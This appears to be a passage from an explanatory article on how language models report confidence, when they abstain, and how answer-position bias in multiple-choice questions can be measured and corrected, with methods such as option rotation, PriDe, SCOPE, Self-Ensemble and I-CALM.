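In Gemma 4, the two probes used almost perpendicular directions in activation space. Most answers fell into one of two clusters along the decision direction. The smaller cluster held 15.7% of the answers, and the model later abstained on 15.3%. At the end of the question, before the options, the decision probe reached only 0.68, so most of the signal appeared later.

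These probes suggest that the decision is largely fixed before the model reads the instruction to make it. They are weaker evidence that the signal isn't an estimate of correctness, because any model with imperfect knowledge should contain more information about what it will do than about whether it is right. Its decision depends entirely on its own computation, while correctness also depends on facts it may have wrong.

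The earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. Kumaran and colleagues trained a probe to predict correctness from Gemma 3's activations just before the answer, and its AUROC was only 0.59. The probe didn't help predict abstention beyond what the two confidence measures already predicted. They found no sign that the model had better information about its errors than its stated confidence reflected.

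A steering experiment in Gemma 4 gives more direct evidence about reported confidence. Kumaran derived one direction from answers with high and low reported confidence and another from answers with high and low token confidence, then removed the part that the two directions shared. Steering the model towards low reported confidence raised its abstention rate on 200 test questions. Steering towards high reported confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already rarely abstained. Steering along the direction specific to token confidence also changed the abstention rate.

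This experiment improves on the earlier steering test because the directions came from activations recorded before abstention was an option. However, it covers only one model; in Gemma 3, the two directions were too similar to separate.

### Standing by a wrong answer

A model's reported confidence can predict whether it will commit to an answer while barely predicting whether the answer is correct. On SimpleQA, Gemma 4 rated an answer it committed to above one it withheld in about 80% of pairs, but it rated a right answer above a wrong one in only 53%.

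A model's confidence rating largely predicts whether it will keep its answer, so someone who has seen a high rating learns little by asking whether the model wants to keep it. Agreement between the two replies can look like confirmation, but both may come from the same mistaken assessment.

On the hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam, Qwen 3 235B with thinking on was right 8.8% of the time but abstained on only 25% of the questions. About nine in ten of the answers it committed to were wrong. It abstained more often when its answer was wrong (27%) than when it was right (7%), but it abstained too rarely for its decision to commit to be much evidence that an answer was right.

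### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how newer systems decline to answer using AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gives 10 wrong answers and declines 30, its rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%.

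A model can get a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the benchmark, at 1%. Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes an index that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives no points for declining. It runs from −100 to 100, and zero means equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The index removes the incentive for blind guessing that Kalai and colleagues criticise in ordinary grading.

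A model can still do well on the index with a high hallucination rate. In September, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 67% and an index of 43, one point below the leader, GPT-6 Astra. If the index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Fable 5.1 was wrong on about 24% of the questions and declined about 9%. Its hallucination rate would then be about 73%, meaning that it gave a wrong answer to that share of the questions it didn't get right and declined the rest.

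Also, not every wrong answer is a guess in the ordinary sense. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has 70% confidence in each of 100 answers. If a right answer adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts one, the model should answer all 100 questions, for an expected score of 40. It would get 30 wrong and decline none, so its hallucination rate would be 100%. Artificial Analysis would have to record the confidence behind each wrong answer to distinguish this model from one that answers at 25% confidence.

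## Checks and corrections that have been tested

Users and researchers can average out the effect of option order, subtract a known preference for a position, or give the model a reason to decline to answer. These methods vary widely in the resources they require, and each addresses only part of the problem. Rearranging the options, for example, does not give the model information it lacks.

### Asking in every order

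The most direct correction is to ask the question once for each rotation of the options and average each option's probabilities. In the river example, the Rhine gets 70% when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, for an average of 57.5%. This is close to the 58% that the evidence supports, so averaging corrects the inflated token confidence as well as the choice of answer. A four-option question takes four queries instead of one.

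Zheng and colleagues tested the method on 20 models that are now old, and average accuracy on MMLU rose by 4.9 percentage points. For GPT-3.5 it rose from 67.2% to 69.8%. Averaging changed 15% of GPT-3.5's answers. Of those changes, 43% replaced a wrong answer with the right one, 29% did the reverse, and the rest swapped one wrong answer for another, so most of the changed answers were wrong afterwards.

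The gain from voting can be much smaller. *Maya a1* (2026) tested voting over about four orders with Laya, a model that returns a choice without writing any text, and accuracy rose only from 69.1% to 69.7%. Further training raised accuracy much more. The resulting model, Maya-v1, scored 86.3% from a single order, and voting didn't improve it. The published figures imply that training also reduced the share of questions on which the answer flipped, from about 26% to about 7%.

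A stricter rule accepts an answer only if the model gives it in every rotation. A model that always picks the same slot never passes, and one that guesses at random among four options passes one time in 64. Order can still affect answers that pass. Ok and colleagues found that about one in ten answers that stayed the same across the four rotations changed under another set of four orders.

Repeating a question with its answer options in the original order is a poor substitute for reordering them, because the model can keep giving an answer that would change in another order. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a test of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 48 graduate-level science questions, with 50 runs in each of three orders. GPT-4.1's most common answer was the same in all three orders on 56% of questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's was the same on 35%.

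### PriDe: estimating the preference and dividing it out

Zheng and colleagues designed PriDe to get some of the benefit of reordering at a lower cost. It reorders a small sample of the questions, for example 5%, to estimate how much probability the model gives each letter regardless of content. This estimate is the prior. PriDe asks each remaining question once and divides the prior out:

$$P_{\text{corrected}}(\text{option}) \propto \frac{P_{\text{observed}}(\text{its letter})}{P_{\text{prior}}(\text{its letter})}$$

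With four options and a 5% sample, this costs 1.15 times as much as asking every question once.

This example uses the river question as the whole sample. A gets 70% in one order and 55% in the other, so B gets 30% and 45%. Averaging the logarithms for each letter and applying the softmax gives a prior of 63% for A and 37% for B. If the model gives A 55% and B 45% on a new question, dividing by the prior gives 0.87 and 1.22, which rescale to 42% and 58%. PriDe therefore changes the answer from A to B. If the model had given A 90%, the corrected figure would be 84% and the answer would still be A.

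In tests by Zheng and colleagues, PriDe changed 4% of GPT-3.5's answers on MMLU. The model's original confidence in those answers averaged 46%, compared with 86% overall, so the correction mostly affected answers the model was unsure of. The standard deviation of accuracy across answer letters fell from 5.5 to 2.8 percentage points, and accuracy rose by 0.8 points. For Llama 2 70B, however, PriDe increased the standard deviation from 4.1 to 5.7 points.

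PriDe needs token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. Zheng and colleagues approximated GPT-3.5's probabilities by sampling 100 answers per prompt. PriDe also assumes that the preference is about the same on every question. Ok and colleagues found that it narrowed the accuracy gap between slots but left the flip rate unchanged, which suggests that many flips come from order effects that differ between questions. Combining the probabilities from each order with those from its reverse lowered the flip rate by about ten points.

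PriDe and averaging both address the gap between the probabilities a model spreads across the options and the single option it picks. Neither makes the model's reported confidence more accurate or gets it to decline to answer.

### SCOPE: moving the right answer

A benchmark author can leave the model's answers alone and move the right answers instead. *SCOPE* first measures a model's slot preference with 1,000 empty prompts, which demand a choice among random letters. If the model picks slot $i$ with probability $p_i$, the method then puts the right answer there with probability

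$$q_i = \frac{1/p_i}{\sum_j 1/p_j}$$

If a model picks the first slot 40% of the time and each of the other three 20% of the time, the right answer goes in the first slot one time in seven and in each of the others two times in seven. A blind guess is then right 22.9% of the time.

Random shuffling would make the chance of a lucky guess exactly 25%, whatever the model's slot preference. *SCOPE* penalises a slot preference instead of only removing its advantage. The paper puts that chance at 0.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on MMLU, while a model without a slot preference would still have 25%. Two models with equal knowledge could therefore get different scores, so random shuffling seems fairer for comparing them. *SCOPE* also assumes that a preference measured on empty prompts carries over to real questions, but Phi-4's preferred slot in the Italian experiment changed with the content of the options.

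In the paper's test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 500 commonsense questions five times each. It gave the same wrong answer all five times on 34 questions in the original arrangement and on 59 under *SCOPE*. Each set of five runs used one fixed order, so the test measures repeatability and provides little evidence about whether answers stay the same when the options are reordered. *SCOPE* needs the answer key, so it can make a benchmark score less dependent on the model's preference for certain answer positions, but it can't help a user whose question has no known answer.

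### Self-Ensemble: splitting long lists

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Ensemble*, found that the average accuracy of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters fell from 90% to 67% as the number of options rose from two to eight. Their method splits the options into random groups, records the probability of each option within its group, and averages these probabilities over many random splits.

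With groups of four and 20 splits, the method raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on an eight-option science test from 73.2% to 80.7%, with similar gains for the other two models. Token confidence also tended to rise on right answers and fall on wrong ones.

Splitting the options into two groups in 20 different ways would normally take 40 prompts, one for each group. Xu and colleagues combine them into a single prompt by changing the attention mask so that the groups can't affect each other, which requires access to the model's internals. They describe the extra computation as marginal, but the model still has to process each option 20 times.

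Random grouping shortens the lists but also moves the options between slots, so part of the gain may come from averaging out position. Reordering was not tested on its own. Comparing the method with an average over shuffled full lists would show how much the shorter lists contribute.

The averages also need care when used as confidence scores. The probabilities within each group add up to 100%, so with two groups the eight averages add up to 200%. On a question like the kiosk one, every option would average 25%, although a blind guess among eight is right only 12.5% of the time.

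### I-CALM: a stated reward for declining

*I-CALM* addresses the problem of models answering even when their confidence is low. Its prompt contains a request for a confidence rating, five principles about honesty and responsibility, and a scoring rule: 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". The points appear only in the prompt and aren't used to train the model. An answer with probability $p$ of being right scores $2p - 1$ points on average, so answering scores better than "I don't know" only if $p$ is above 70%.

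The main test used short factual questions without answer options.

| Model | Questions answered with *I-CALM* | Wrong among answers given, ordinary prompt | Wrong among answers given, *I-CALM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.4% | 53.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70.6% | 44.4% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.7% | 68.3% | 51.5% |

The prompt adds no model calls and made the answers users would see more reliable. To find out what the models would have answered, the researchers asked for a best guess after each "I don't know". GPT-5 mini had said "I don't know" in place of 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its right ones.

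The models still answered too often. If they had answered only when they were at least 70% likely to be right, no more than about 30% of their answers would have been wrong. All three had a higher error rate, so each would have earned more points by declining every question.

The models also didn't use the payoffs to calculate when to answer. With a penalty of 100 points for a wrong answer, the best policy was to answer only above 99.4% confidence. But about 42% of GPT-5 mini's answers were wrong whether the penalty was 1 point or 100. Raising the reward for declining had a much larger effect. A user who adopts this prompt should therefore check how often the model declines rather than assume it will apply the stated threshold.

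### A fair guess is still a guess

If only position affected the model's choice in the kiosk question, averaging over every order would give each of the four colours 25%. The program must still return one colour, and choosing at random would be no more accurate than always choosing the first option. Removing position bias can improve accuracy only when the bias is overriding some evidence about the answer.

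Fine-tuning a model to give the same answer when the options are reordered may not help either. *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers* (2026), a study of video question answering, reports negative results from this approach.

Stable answers are right more often than unstable ones, but part of that link comes from the measurement itself, because a model has only one way to be consistently right and several ways to be wrong. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) compared errors on unstable and stable questions for a model that returns probabilities without writing text. On cybersecurity questions, the error ratio was 2.93. A simulated model with the same accuracy and consistency but no position preference had a ratio of 5.43, so a high ratio is not evidence that position bias caused the errors.

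A model's reported confidence can also become steadier without becoming more accurate. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes training Qwen3-14B to state the confidence that a probe finds in its activations. When the answer options were reordered, the model's stated confidence changed half as much as that of a version trained on the model's past accuracy. But on training questions that the model never answered correctly, the probe's average confidence score was 0.71.

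### Combining confidence with stability

Someone who asks a question with the options in more than one order can check both whether the reported confidence is high and whether the answer stays the same. The table shows four invented results for the river question and counts confidence of 70% or less as low. The "position removed" column averages the log-odds from the two orders. This assumes that order adds only a fixed bonus and that the reported confidence includes it.

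| Confidence and stability | Rhine's probability when first / second | Position removed | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, stable | 93% / 81% | 88% | The Rhine is a well-supported answer, but could still be wrong |
| High, flips | 94% / 10% | 57% | The confidence is unreliable and the question is undecided |
| Low, stable | 62% / 58% | 60% | The content slightly favours the Rhine |
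| Low, flips | 70% / 45% | 58% | The question is undecided |

High confidence with a stable answer is the best of the four results, but it doesn't prove that the answer is correct, because a mistaken belief about rivers would be as stable under reordering as a correct one. In the order-swapping tests, all of GPT-6 Astra's highly confident disagreements with the benchmark remained when the order changed.

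When a highly confident answer flips, the model must be overconfident, because at most one of the two answers can be right. In the example, the model gives the Rhine 94% and then the Elbe 90%, so its average confidence is 92% but its accuracy is at most 50%. Such flips are rare in some models and fairly common in others. In *Maya a1*, 7.6% of answers flipped in the most confident third of Laya's questions. For Maya-v1, the figure was 0.7% among questions in the same confidence range.

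The least tested case is when a model reports low confidence but chooses the same option in every order. In theory, something in the content favours that option, but it could be real evidence or an irrelevant association. For example, a model might choose green for the kiosk in every order because it associates kiosks with green paint. Shaik and colleagues measured how often stable verdicts were right, but not separately for high and low confidence. Stability is therefore not a good reason to treat a reported 60% as if it were 90%.

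Flips are more common when confidence is low. Laya's answers flipped on 54% of the questions in its least confident third. Theory suggests that the options are nearly tied in these cases, but that inference can be wrong. When models compared research proposals in *Tampered ML*, their reasoning often identified the planted flaw in the order in which they chose correctly. The pick deserves little trust in this case, but the reasoning may still be worth reading.

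No study described here reports accuracy for all four combinations of confidence and stability. The evidence supports treating a confident, stable answer as the most reliable, but how much more reliable it is than a hesitant, stable one is unknown.

### Asking a single question

An open question is usually a better way to learn a fact, because a list of options gives the model clues that the person may not have intended and lets the model's preference for certain positions affect its answer. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared 27 models with and without answer options. Models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. Random guessing explains only part of this gain, since a model that gets 60% on open questions would reach only 70% by guessing among four options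 on the rest.

A list makes sense when the options are the real alternatives, such as three treatments that a doctor has offered. The person can ask again with the options rotated until each has appeared in every position. Reversing the list takes fewer attempts but is less thorough, and with three or five options it leaves the middle one in the same place. Each attempt should be a new conversation, since earlier answers can affect later ones and models tend to be more confident in an answer presented as their own.

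If the answer changes when the options are reordered, reordering them again is unlikely to settle the question. A relevant document or a calculation might, because it adds evidence. It is also worth telling the model that "I don't know" is acceptable, though the *I-CALM* results suggest that the model will still sometimes answer when it shouldn't.

### Comparing two texts

Anyone using a model to choose between two essays or two job applications should run every comparison in both orders. If the verdicts differ, it is fair to call a tie or have a person decide. This doubles the number of runs, but the result from a single order can be badly misleading, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6 in *Tampered ML*.

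Checking only the low-confidence cases would take less computation. In *Maya a1*, the least confident third of Laya's questions contained about 70% of its flips, and the least confident two thirds contained about 90%. Confidence was averaged over several orders, so confidence from a single order would probably identify fewer flips. Some judges are highly confident on most of the pairs they flip, so it is safer to test this shortcut on a sample in both orders first.

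When the right verdicts are known, both-orders accuracy is the natural score. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) uses it for pairs and calls it "consistent accuracy", but for multiple-choice questions the paper uses the same name for the accuracy of the most common answer over all 24 orders. This is a much looser standard, because the most common answer can be correct even if the model answers differently in many of the orders.

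### Reporting a benchmark score

A benchmark report should give the flip rate alongside average accuracy, since accuracy can stay steady while individual answers change. *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers* reports the flip rate over ten orders and the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy. It also found that different models flipped on the same questions more often than expected by chance, so a list of these questions could help the benchmark's author find ambiguous ones. Repeating some prompts in the same order would show how much of the flip rate is random variation.

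Using all 24 orders of four options takes a lot of computation, so *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) considers smaller sets, including the four rotations and the original order with its reverse. The rotations are better for removing a fixed slot preference. With only the original and its reverse, two options stay in the outer slots and the other two in the inner ones, so a preference for the ends of the list would remain.

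Raman and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores were a good guide to open-ended performance when models could reason before seeing the answer options. A test meant to predict how a model will do without options should therefore let it reason first. Reasoning models are harder to test this way because they can reason again once the options appear. In some tests, the researchers replaced the correct option with a statement that no other option was correct, and most models' scores fell by 2 to 15 points.

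Open answers avoid choice by position but are harder to grade, and many questions don't work without their options. Raman and colleagues removed MMLU-Pro questions that were incomplete sentences or contained phrases such as "which of the following", which left about 59% of the test. Switching a benchmark to open answers may therefore change which questions it includes, so its new scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones.
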